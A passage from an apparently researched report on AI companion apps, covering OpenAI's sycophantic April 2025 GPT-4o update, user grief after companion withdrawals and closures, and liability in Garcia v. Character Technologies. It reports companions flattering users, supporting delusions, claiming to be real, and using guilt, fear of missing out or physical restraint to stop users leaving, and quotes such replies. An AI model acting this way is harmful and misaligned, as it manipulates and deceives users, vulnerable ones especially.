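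In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, much like the safety store proposed above. Together with new training, the summaries raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations. A rate that rises by 50% must have started at 67% or lower, so this test was harder than the one that produced the 95% figure. The work covers only acute dangers such as suicide and violence, so it may do little for a user when no single remark signals a crisis.

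### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model update can change a companion's character for everyone at once. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The updated model praised almost any idea a user had and, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, even supported delusions.

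OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. In the last stage of training, developers adjust a model towards replies that score well on several reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

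Before the launch, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns.

By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Including the original update, it had changed ChatGPT's character three times in less than a week.

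In its first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The UK trial of warm and cold models also suggests that a provider that uses brief user trials to choose a companion's character is selecting for good first impressions.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to announce subtle changes and to consider letting volunteers test some updates early. These commitments are sensible, but they rely on the company to act on a tester's vague unease even when the measurements are favorable, which it failed to do in April.

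### When another model answers

A provider can also swap the model partway through a conversation. A week after its post on long chats, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. By October 2025, it had begun moving sensitive conversations that started with other models to safer models.

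Switching a distressed user to a model that handles distress better makes sense, but for someone attached to a companion, the switch may come at the worst moment. Suppose the man of 40 tells his companion that he can't see the point of going on. A different model writes the next reply. It has the conversation in its prompt but uses none of the familiar jokes or turns of phrase, and he may feel that a stranger has interrupted just after he said the hardest thing. The user who wrote of a companion "trapped behind the Safety Layer" saw safety measures in a similar way.

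*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory that may explain the reaction. In this theory, people recognise a long-term artificial partner by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour and its relationship to them, and they give these unequal weight. A routed reply can keep the shared history but change the behaviour, so the user gets conflicting evidence about whether this is the same partner. The theory is about robots and has not yet been tested.

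Routing some messages to a different model makes safeguards more consistent but the companion's character less so. That is the right priority when a life is at risk, but most switches may happen when none is. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A router that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would make 45 correct switches and about 1,000 mistaken ones, or roughly 22 mistaken switches for every correct one. Real routers also respond to other kinds of distress, and their error rates may be better or worse, but when a danger is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most switches mistaken.

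A provider could hide the switch by having the safer model imitate the companion. Users would notice no interruption, but they would not know what was answering them, which conflicts with the duty of candour. It is more honest to tell users in advance that another model may reply, and to label its replies. This is also probably less alarming than an unexplained change of voice. For milder signs of risk, the provider could keep the companion and repeat its safety instructions.

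### What a provider can promise

Providers have good tools for some kinds of consistency and poor ones for others, so a promise should be specific about what it covers.

| Consistency | What a provider can promise today | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | To repeat the character and safety instructions regularly, and to end very long sessions | That the companion's manner will never drift |
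| Across sessions | To show users the stored memories and let them correct mistakes | That the companion will recall everything, or always recall the right thing |
| Across model versions | To give notice, compare the old and new models before release, and keep the old one until a stated date | That a new model will feel like the same companion |
| Of safeguards | To run a separate crisis monitor, test it early and late in conversations, and publish both results | That it will catch every crisis |

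A company that rents its model from a supplier can promise to keep a version available only for as long as the supplier does. Even a provider with its own model will eventually retire it, which may upset users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users experienced OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 as a personal loss.

Published test results would be more useful to users than a general assurance that the companion is safe. A provider might report that its companion responded properly to 96 of 100 simulated crises at message 5 and to 88 at message 500. Parents and regulators could then compare products, and the provider would have a reason to reduce the decline. The tests should include scattered hints as well as plain statements, since GPT-5.5's results fell from 59% to 3% when hints replaced plain statements and nothing else changed.

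## What happens to users when a companion is changed or shut down?

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. Luka, the company that makes Replika, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

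Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote on Reddit that they were in crisis, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day after it. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). No similar shift towards negative posts occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

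Mental health posts rose fivefold, but the numbers are small and come from matching phrases such as "I feel alone". When the researchers read 100 posts about serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, though nearly all of those blamed the change to Replika. Another 321 posts after the update mentioned refunds, so many users were also reacting to the loss of something they had paid for.

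To separate mourning from disappointment, the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing a favourite app, but to mourn the Replika more. On a 100-point scale, their expected mourning was 64 for the Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. These users came from Replika's official forums, so they were probably more attached than most users.

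Posts before and after an event cannot prove what caused a change in mood, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the company also offered to restore the original companion, mourning after the cold update was 39, about a quarter lower.

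The Soulmate app closed later in 2023, after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. According to Do and colleagues' summary of her study, users often described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and they tried to rebuild their companions on other platforms. One man, whom Scientific American calls Mike, told Banks about Anne, the companion he had lost: "I hope she can come back."

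*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes that exposure to a company's closure decisions and the lack of any natural endpoint to the relationship are both harmful traits of companions. The two are connected, because a relationship that has no reason to end will often last until the company ends it.

### GPT-4o and Character.AI

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, which some of them described as a friend. After an outcry, OpenAI made earlier models available again. According to Futurism's *404 Boyfriends*, users then complained that their companions still seemed different and that GPT-4o no longer engaged in sexual talk. Bringing back a model under the same name may therefore not restore the companion if the provider has changed its safeguards or instructions.

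A study of the #Keep4o campaign found that people objected partly because they relied on the model for practical tasks and partly because they were attached to it. Whether users could still choose between models strongly affected how they judged the change. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a comparison of Reddit posts about ChatGPT's model replacement and Replika's removal of role-play. Users complained about both changes, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health and more often wrote that the companion's persona was completely gone. In both groups, those who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write this way. However, Replika attracts people who want a companion, while people use ChatGPT for many purposes, so the comparison cannot show that removing role-play hurts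 users more than replacing a model.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat with its companions by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and it presented the ban as a safety measure. Some users found losing access highly distressing.

Character.AI's adult users may lose their companions for a different reason, because the company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) reports that it still had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Disney planned to offer $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The company expected to complete a sale in late November or early December and said it might close if no viable buyer appeared.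 Users would be able to export their data, but the company did not promise that their characters could continue elsewhere, and 爱范儿 points out that a chat log cannot preserve how a character would have answered next.

### China's closures in July 2026

On Friday 3 July 2026, ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, told users that its "agents" would go offline on 15 July. These were characters with their own personality, speaking style and memory, which users could create. Alibaba's Qwen sent a similar notice the next day, saying it would switch off human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and all others on 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao also issued an alert, according to local media cited in *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

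*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason. But 15 July was also the day China's Interim Measures on human-like AI took effect, and a ByteDance employee said in an interview for *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (刘, 任 and 陈, 2026) that they were the direct cause. The employee said that users had made so many agents, for so many purposes, that the company could hardly review them as the rules required. Some users had turned tools such as a spoken-language tutor into romantic partners, and closing every agent was the cheapest way to avoid the risk.

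The Measures did not require such broad closures. They exempt tutors and work assistants that involve no sustained emotional interaction, yet both companies removed those too. MiniMax, which runs a rival companion app, told 刘 and colleagues that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business. If large companies find it easier to leave the market than to comply, a rule against emotional dependence can end relationships it would have allowed.

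Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who had talked to a Doubao character for most of two years, at one point for more than five hours a day. She said he had pulled her out of a "spiral of self-doubt", and losing him felt like a breakup. Another woman had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, but she still grieved when it ended. She moved her data to another ByteDance app and paid for a new version of him on a third platform.

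Her case is hard to judge. She closely resembles the users a rule against dependence is meant to protect, and a year later she may be glad the agent is gone. But the closure did not immediately end her dependence, because she went looking for a replacement.

Reports differ on what users could take with them. Sixth Tone contrasts Qwen's immediate shutdown with Doubao's three-month grace period for moving characters to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. 刘 and colleagues also write that only ByteDance offered a way to migrate, but that an agent's memory of past conversations could not be moved. According to the notice quoted in IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), users can create new agents in Maoxiang, which is less than moving their existing ones.

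Qwen's users had some chance to save their conversations, even though its shutdown was described as "immediate". Beijing Business Today's *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that anyone with version 6.12.9 or later of the app could export conversations and view their own agents' settings before the closure. Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) reports that Doubao's users could "view and export" theirs until 15 October. But Doubao had no button that exported everything. One user with tens of thousands of messages said she would have to scroll through and tick them one at a time. At one message a second, 35,000 messages would take almost ten hours.

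These accounts are mostly consistent if we distinguish export from migration. Qwen offered an export tool for a few days, while Doubao offered a slow export method for three months and migration to Maoxiang, where the character would have to start again. A user who tried Maoxiang told reporters that after 15 to 20 minutes she had to wait, watch advertisements or pay 25 yuan a month.

### Comparing thirty disruptions

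Do and colleagues compiled a list of 30 disruptions that occurred on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The list ends too early to include the Chinese closures. They searched for news about 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, and separately for services that had already shut down. They sorted the disruptions into six types.

| Type of disruption | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
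| Withdrawal of a companion, model or whole service | 11 | Soulmate closes; OpenAI removes GPT-4o |
| Less interaction, or less of it kept | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat |
| Narrower range of permitted interaction | 5 | Character.AI restricts romance for teenagers |
| New underlying model | 4 | OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's app disappears from the iPhone store |
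| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika ends erotic role-play |

Companies made 15 of the 30 changes for reasons of safety or regulatory compliance, 11 for commercial or organisational reasons and 5 as part of product development (one change had two reasons). The safety and compliance category also includes Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims, and changes that app stores demanded. Even so, many of the changes were attempts to protect people, and companies often handled them badly. All five restrictions on what users could talk about had a safety or regulatory reason. Companies explained none of the five adequately beforehand, and offered users practical help with only one.

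Luka could probably have given most of its users some warning, because it had 20 days to meet Italy's demands and the order did not cover users in other countries. In other cases, a company under pressure from a regulator may have little time to prepare users.

Do and colleagues then scored every disruption as high or low on four risk factors:

- **Relational discontinuity** (high in 22 of 30): the change removes or greatly restricts something that users relied on to keep up the relationship. The withdrawal of GPT-4o scored high, while the flattering update scored low because the same model and functions were still there.
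- **Population vulnerability** (9 of 30): the change directly affects a group known in advance to be vulnerable. One example is the closure of Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten.
- **Communication deficit** (20 of 30): the company did not tell users enough beforehand about what would change, for whom and when.
- **Transition-support deficit** (22 of 30): the company offered no concrete help, such as an export tool, temporary access to the old model, a refund or a farewell conversation.

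All four depend on facts available before the change takes effect, so a company could use them to score a planned update.

### What changed on Reddit

The team collected 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums for the 19 disruptions that had a clear date and an active enough Reddit community. The data run from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. The team used classifiers to label each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness, and a word list to score the emotional tone and intensity of grief.

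The researchers used an interrupted time-series model, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the actual posts depart from it. The expected level of, say, anxiety on day *t* is

α + β*t* + λ*x* + *D*(θ + ψ*t*)

α is the forum's usual level and β is its existing daily trend. The term *x* is the same measure on the same day in three unaffected forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and λ is how closely the companion forum follows them. Including these forums keeps a week of bad news from counting as an effect of the disruption. *D* is 0 before the disruption and 1 from the day it happens, so θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The model estimates the effects of all 19 disruptions together, along with how much θ and ψ differ between high and low scores on each risk factor.

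For a disruption with an average risk profile, three kinds of expression jumped at once.

| Expression | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

The emotional intensity of grief language also rose, by 0.23 standard deviations. These shifts are modest for a forum as a whole. If 2% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2%.

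The differences between disruptions were larger. The next table shows how much bigger the immediate jump was for disruptions that scored high on a factor than for those that scored low. A dash means the researchers found no reliable difference.

| Expression | High relational discontinuity | No transition support |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Stress | +12.3% | – |
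| Depression | +9.7% | +7.7% |

Only the result for suicidal thoughts and the two for loneliness have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The others met a looser requirement, under which Do and colleagues expected no more than 5% of the effects they kept to point in the wrong direction. Even the strongest results are imprecise. The interval for suicidal thoughts runs from about 10% to 91%.

Poor communication made no reliable difference to users' immediate reaction, but signs of depression then rose by 1.4% a day compared with disruptions that companies had explained in advance. Whether the users were vulnerable made no reliable difference either, though the sample had few cases involving vulnerable users.

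Where relational discontinuity was high, the grief language was more intense but also more positive. The Replika study may explain why. Posts classified as joyful also increased after that update, but when the researchers read them, many were jokes, declarations of loyalty and fond memories of the old companion. Software that scores emotion by counting words can rate such expressions of grief as positive.

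### How much weight the Reddit study can bear

The sample generally included a disruption only if users had lost access entirely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. Updates that nobody minded are missing, so the average jump applies to controversial changes, not to updates in general. The true gap between high- and low-discontinuity disruptions could also be wider than the study found, because all 11 withdrawals scored high and could enter without any protest, while low-scoring changes had to have upset people to qualify.

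The classifiers may also misread Reddit posts. They were trained on forums for people with depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts, and someone who writes "they killed her and I can't go on with this app" may use similar words without being in danger. The mix of people posting can also change. After the update, posts on the Replika forums rose from 93 to 374 a day. If upset users who had never posted before join a forum, its share of distressed posts rises even if the existing posters feel no worse. People who withdraw in despair have the opposite effect, because they stop posting and drop out of the data.

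Transition support was not randomly assigned either. A company that builds an export tool may also have explained the disruption better, treated its users better for years or had users who were less attached. The model adjusts for the other three risk factors, but it has only 19 disruptions with which to estimate the separate effects of all four.

The two-week limit matters most for policy. In the model, the extra loneliness after an unsupported disruption shrinks by 3.8% a day and would disappear in about ten days, while the average increase in stress would disappear in about fifteen. But these estimates are rough, and the team found no reliable decline in suicidal expression over the same period. By comparison, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual requires grief to persist for at least six months before it counts as a disorder.

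The study also doesn't measure the harm that protective changes prevent. It can detect distress when Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers, but not any suicides the closure may have prevented. So the finding that protective changes hurt people is not a reason to avoid them, but companies should plan for their side effects as they would for any other risk.

### Does a warning help?

Kim and colleagues (2026), whom Do and colleagues cite, ran an experiment in which they ended an immersive interaction with an AI either suddenly or after warning people. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was greatest among people who had become more attached. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a Reddit comparison because the researchers controlled who was warned. However, the interaction was part of a study, and few participants probably had as much to lose as Li did.

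Reactions on Reddit to real disruptions do not clearly confirm the result, since good communication had no reliable effect on the immediate reaction. Timing is unlikely to explain this. When a company gives notice, some of the distress comes that day, before the date the model treats as the start of the disruption, which would make warned disruptions look milder than they were. The scoring is a more plausible explanation, because it counts Soulmate's one week of notice as adequate, just as it would three months, and a week may be too short to help much.

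A warning can also cause worry. De Freitas and colleagues asked people to imagine different updates to a companion. Some learned that their companion was unchanged but that they could go back to the old version. They scored 16 for mourning, twice the score of people who learned only that nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. Announcing every small technical update could have a similar effect, so companies would do better to save warnings for changes users are likely to notice.

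### Why some updates feel like a death

Ru calls a user's judgement of whether an artificial partner is still the same one after a change an "identity-continuity appraisal". The user compares the new version with their memory of the partner's appearance, behaviour and relationship to them. Judgements range from "the same, slightly different" to "somebody else". They also depend on where the change came from and whether the user had a say in it.

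The theory fits several of the cases. Replika's update kept the companion's name, face and chat history, but a companion that had acted as a partner now changed the subject. A character rebuilt in Maoxiang can have the old name and personality, but not the memory of its past with the user. A Chinese technology executive told 刘 and colleagues that companion companies had faced crowds of angry users after installing a better model, because users no longer saw the smarter character as the same person.

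De Freitas and colleagues tested something close to this with 302 companion users. Some imagined that their companion had become much better at understanding language. Others imagined that it could now hold thousands of conversations at once and was in love with more than 600 other users. Both groups agreed that the app had improved technically.

| Imagined update | Feeling that the companion is no longer the same (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
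|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better language skills | 46 | 21 |
| Loves hundreds of other users | 57 | 40 |

Better language skills made the companion seem considerably less like itself but caused little mourning. When the companion loved hundreds of others, the sense of a changed identity rose by only 11 points, but mourning nearly doubled. So a changed identity is probably not enough by itself to make an update feel like a death. Whether the companion still has the same relationship with the user seems to matter more, though Ru treats this as just one of three factors.

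A provider that cannot keep everything during an update should first protect what the companion is to the user, such as their shared history and the role it plays, and can change its vocabulary or speed more freely. The evidence for this is still thin, because the scenarios were imaginary and Ru's theory is untested. A provider could test it by letting volunteers try versions of a new model that keep different parts of the old companion, and asking which one they recognise.

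### Scoring Doubao and Qwen

The Chinese closures are a good test of the risk factors because two companies did nearly the same thing within the same two weeks. The scores below come from applying Do and colleagues' definitions to the reported facts.

| Risk factor | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High: users can no longer talk to their agents | High: the same |
| Population vulnerability | Low: the closure affects users in general | Low: the same |
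| Communication deficit | Low: 12 days' notice with dates, though a vague reason | Low, but only just: 6 days' notice for user-made agents |
| Transition-support deficit | Low: 92 days to save chats after the closure, and a sister app | Low if the export tool worked as reported, otherwise high |

Both closures score well, and their scores can be identical even though Doubao's users had three months longer to save what they wanted. Most disruptions in the study had poor communication and no transition support. These two closures had some communication and some support, but people still grieved. The factors are a useful checklist for finding what a company has forgotten, but yes-or-no scores are too coarse to rank two closures that both meet the minimum.

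Qwen's last score depends on a fact on which press reports differ. National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) confirms that Qwen advised users to copy, screenshot or export important conversations before the deadline. A person who was travelling that week, or had an old version of the app, could still have lost everything. A finer scale would measure the days of notice, the days left to save data after closure and the time it takes to export a year of chats, and would record whether the companion's memory can be transferred.

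Some users were also vulnerable despite the low score for vulnerability. 刘 and colleagues interviewed a girl about to enter her last year of school, whose classmates had once insulted her over a leg condition. She had talked to one agent for over 200 days, and the basic rule she gave her characters was "don't look down on me". The definition leaves her out because Doubao closed its agents to everyone, not to teenagers in particular. Do and colleagues have a sound reason for this, since a score based on who turned out to suffer would make the theory true by definition. But before a closure, a company could check its own records to see how many of its users are minors or talk to a companion for hours every day.

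### Finding out whether the distress lasts

Nobody yet knows whether most users recover within weeks, find a new companion or are still struggling a year later. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people before a closure and again afterwards, for example after a week, a month, three months, six months and a year. They would use standard questionnaires on depression, loneliness and grief, and ask how much time users spend with other people and with any new companion. Researchers could run the first survey between the announcement and the closure. Doubao's 12 days' notice would have been long enough, although the news would already have upset users.

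The surveys would also need a comparison group, such as users of a similar app that stays open. Otherwise researchers could mistake seasonal loneliness for lasting grief over the closure. If users of the closed app were doing as well as the comparison group within three months, notice and an export tool would probably be enough for most people. If a small group stayed far worse off, researchers would miss them by looking only at averages, and companies would need a way to identify and help them. If people felt better only after starting with another companion, the closure would have shifted their dependence to another company.

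Providers could answer the question about support more directly by running an experiment. A company that plans to retire a model could randomly give some users one month's notice and others three, or offer half of them a farewell conversation, and let outside researchers follow and compare the groups. Everyone would get at least the support the company had planned to give. Until a provider does this, the advice to offer exports and temporary access rests on the Reddit comparison and common sense, both of which favor it.

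A Fudan University researcher quoted by Sixth Tone says that society does not recognise grief over a lost AI companion, and that people can recover only once others acknowledge it. Futurism reports that after a woman's farewell letter to her AI boyfriend spread online, strangers mocked her for mourning something that could not feel. People who expect that response may tell neither their friends nor a doctor, and their distress would then be missing from clinic records as well as from Reddit. This is another reason to ask users directly instead of waiting for them to seek help.

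## Who is responsible for emotional dependence?

Responsibility for emotional dependence is harder to assign than responsibility for shutting down a companion, which is clearly the provider's act. Dependence builds up over months, and the provider, the maker of the underlying model, the app store, the user's parents and the user can each blame the others.

Providers could be at fault for causing dependence, profiting from it, or failing to act once it is visible. A provider can be at fault in some of these ways but not others. Suppose a woman starts talking to an AI companion after a divorce and later tries several times to quit. The provider may not have caused her loneliness, but it earns money from her subscription and can see her failed attempts to leave in its records.

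| Party | Part in causing dependence | Profit | What it can see and do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sets the character, memory, notifications and rewards | Subscriptions, advertising | Has the full record of use and can change the companion |
| Model maker | Trains in warmth and flattery | Fees from the provider | Rarely follows individual users, but can retrain the model |
| App store | Lists the app and shows its age rating | A share of subscriptions | Sees no chats, but can remove the app |
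| Parents | Allow access | None | May notice a child withdrawing, but seldom see the chats |
| User | Chooses to continue | None | Knows his own habits, but may notice the problem late |

The provider has the most control and information, so the case against it is the easiest to make. In its defence, users write many of the characters, another company may have trained the model, and most users may never become dependent. That defence is weaker if the provider's own choices keep people talking.

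### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies the moment when a user tries to leave. It first checks whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, rising to more than half in some of the longest chats. A goodbye therefore gives the software a clear signal that an engaged user is about to leave.

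The team then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline rate of 37.4% excludes Flourish; across all 1,200 farewells, the rate was 31%.

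In a later experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how much its maker deserved to be sued. The table combines the results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages users then sent | Deserves to be sued (0–100) |
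|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 17 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 31 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 20 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 17 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 37 |
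| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The plain farewell in the second experiment had slightly different wording.)

Every tactic the team tested kept people talking longer. Appeals to the fear of missing out worked best, by making people curious, while the harsher replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, about three-quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one, after a pleading reply from the companion, told it to take care of itself too.

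People did not think the maker of the "one more thing" companion deserved to be sued more than the maker of the plain one. Complaints are therefore a poor way to identify the tactic that keeps users longest.

The experiments measured how long people stayed, not whether they became dependent. The "one more thing" reply kept people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a plain farewell. At that rate, someone who said goodbye three times a day would lose about 25 hours a year, though the true figure would probably be lower because most people would learn that the "one more thing" was trivial.

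The audit also cannot show who introduced the tactics. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI host many characters that users made, so some of the tactics may come from those users. But Replika offers a single companion of its own and still used the tactics in almost a third of cases, so the likely causes there are the provider's instructions and the model's training.

### How training can produce clinging that nobody intended

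Developers commonly train a chatbot by asking people which of two replies they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* so that the gap in scores predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score well. A penalty with strength β keeps it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this works perfectly, training multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by

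e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β).

Suppose that 55 out of 100 raters prefer a reply with "one more thing" to a plain goodbye. The gap in scores is then 0.2. With β at 0.1, a typical value, training multiplies the odds of the "one more thing" reply by about 7.4. A chatbot that gave such replies to 10% of goodbyes would then give them to about 45%. The raters' slight preference is enough to cause this increase, even though nobody asked for it.

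The raters also judge short exchanges. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions and then offer them for sustained use, even though the appeal of warmth fades. A rater who sees one charming goodbye can't tell how a user would feel about the fiftieth.

Companies that optimise for engagement create the problem more directly. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who got the "one more thing" reply sent many more messages but expected no more enjoyment from continuing (57 out of 100, compared with 58 after a plain goodbye, among those who had chatted for 15 minutes). A company would choose the "one more thing" reply if it compared the two by messages sent, but would have no reason to if it compared them by enjoyment.

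The flattery that comes with warmth may also be worst for the users most at risk. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which the flattery increased when users revealed they were vulnerable.

Lack of intent is a good defense against an accusation of deliberate manipulation, but a weaker one against a claim of negligence, which depends on what a company should have foreseen. After OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering update in April 2025, large developers cannot easily argue that this side effect was unforeseeable.

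### What the other parties could have done

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after ten months on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which the court had to treat as true at that stage. She alleges that Setzer became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones* that asked him to stay faithful to it. His parents saw that he spent more time alone and had quit the basketball team. They took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Later they confiscated his phone, but he found it.

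One fair reason to hold **parents** responsible is that they can see a child withdraw from family life in a way no company can. Sewell's parents noticed and acted, but they lacked the one fact that would have helped, which the provider had. Parents can share responsibility only to the extent that someone tells them what the app does, and they cannot protect lonely adults.

The **app store** is partly responsible for who can use a companion app. According to the complaint, Character.AI was rated 12+ until August 2024, and parents rely on such ratings. But a store can't see users' conversations, and Character.AI was also available on the web, so Sewell could still have used it if the store had removed the app. It seems fair to hold stores responsible only for accurate ratings and age checks.

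**Model makers** are a harder case. Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked and where, she alleged, the underlying model was first built. The court let her argue that Google had made a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped to distribute that product by supplying computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that any company that supplies a model could then be strictly liable for whatever others build with it. Model makers might then keep their models for their own products.

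A fairer division would hold the model maker responsible for behavior it trained into the model, such as flattery, and the provider responsible for the character, memory and notifications it added. Injured users also have a practical reason to want to sue both companies, since a small provider may be unable to pay damages.

Most of the evidence that Google knew about its models' risks came from its own employees, who had researched them. If such research counts against a company in court, other companies may decide not to do it. Courts could make this less likely by giving credit to companies that acted on what they found.

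The **user** is the last candidate. An adult can close the app, and many do. Vecchione and colleagues argue that continuing is often a constrained choice, because many of the people they interviewed knew the risks but had no better option. One could not afford therapy at $200, or even at a service's reduced rate. It is therefore harsh to blame users, though the provider did not make therapy expensive.

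In California and most other states, a jury can divide fault among several parties, including the user. If it set a user's losses at $100,000 and found him 30% responsible, he would recover $70,000 from the others.

### What the court decided in Garcia

Garcia's suit relied on four main theories that also appear in later cases. In May 2025 the court let all four go ahead.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | Why the court allowed it |
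|---|---|---|
| Defective design | An unsafe product caused the harm | The alleged design faults made the harmful conversations possible |
| Failure to warn | A warning would have prevented the harm | Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and broke it | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
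| Deceptive practice | Deception caused a loss | Characters insisted they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |

The court rejected a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed one for unjust enrichment, based on Sewell's $9.99 monthly subscription and his personal data. That ruling was the closest the case came to treating profit from dependence as a wrong in itself.

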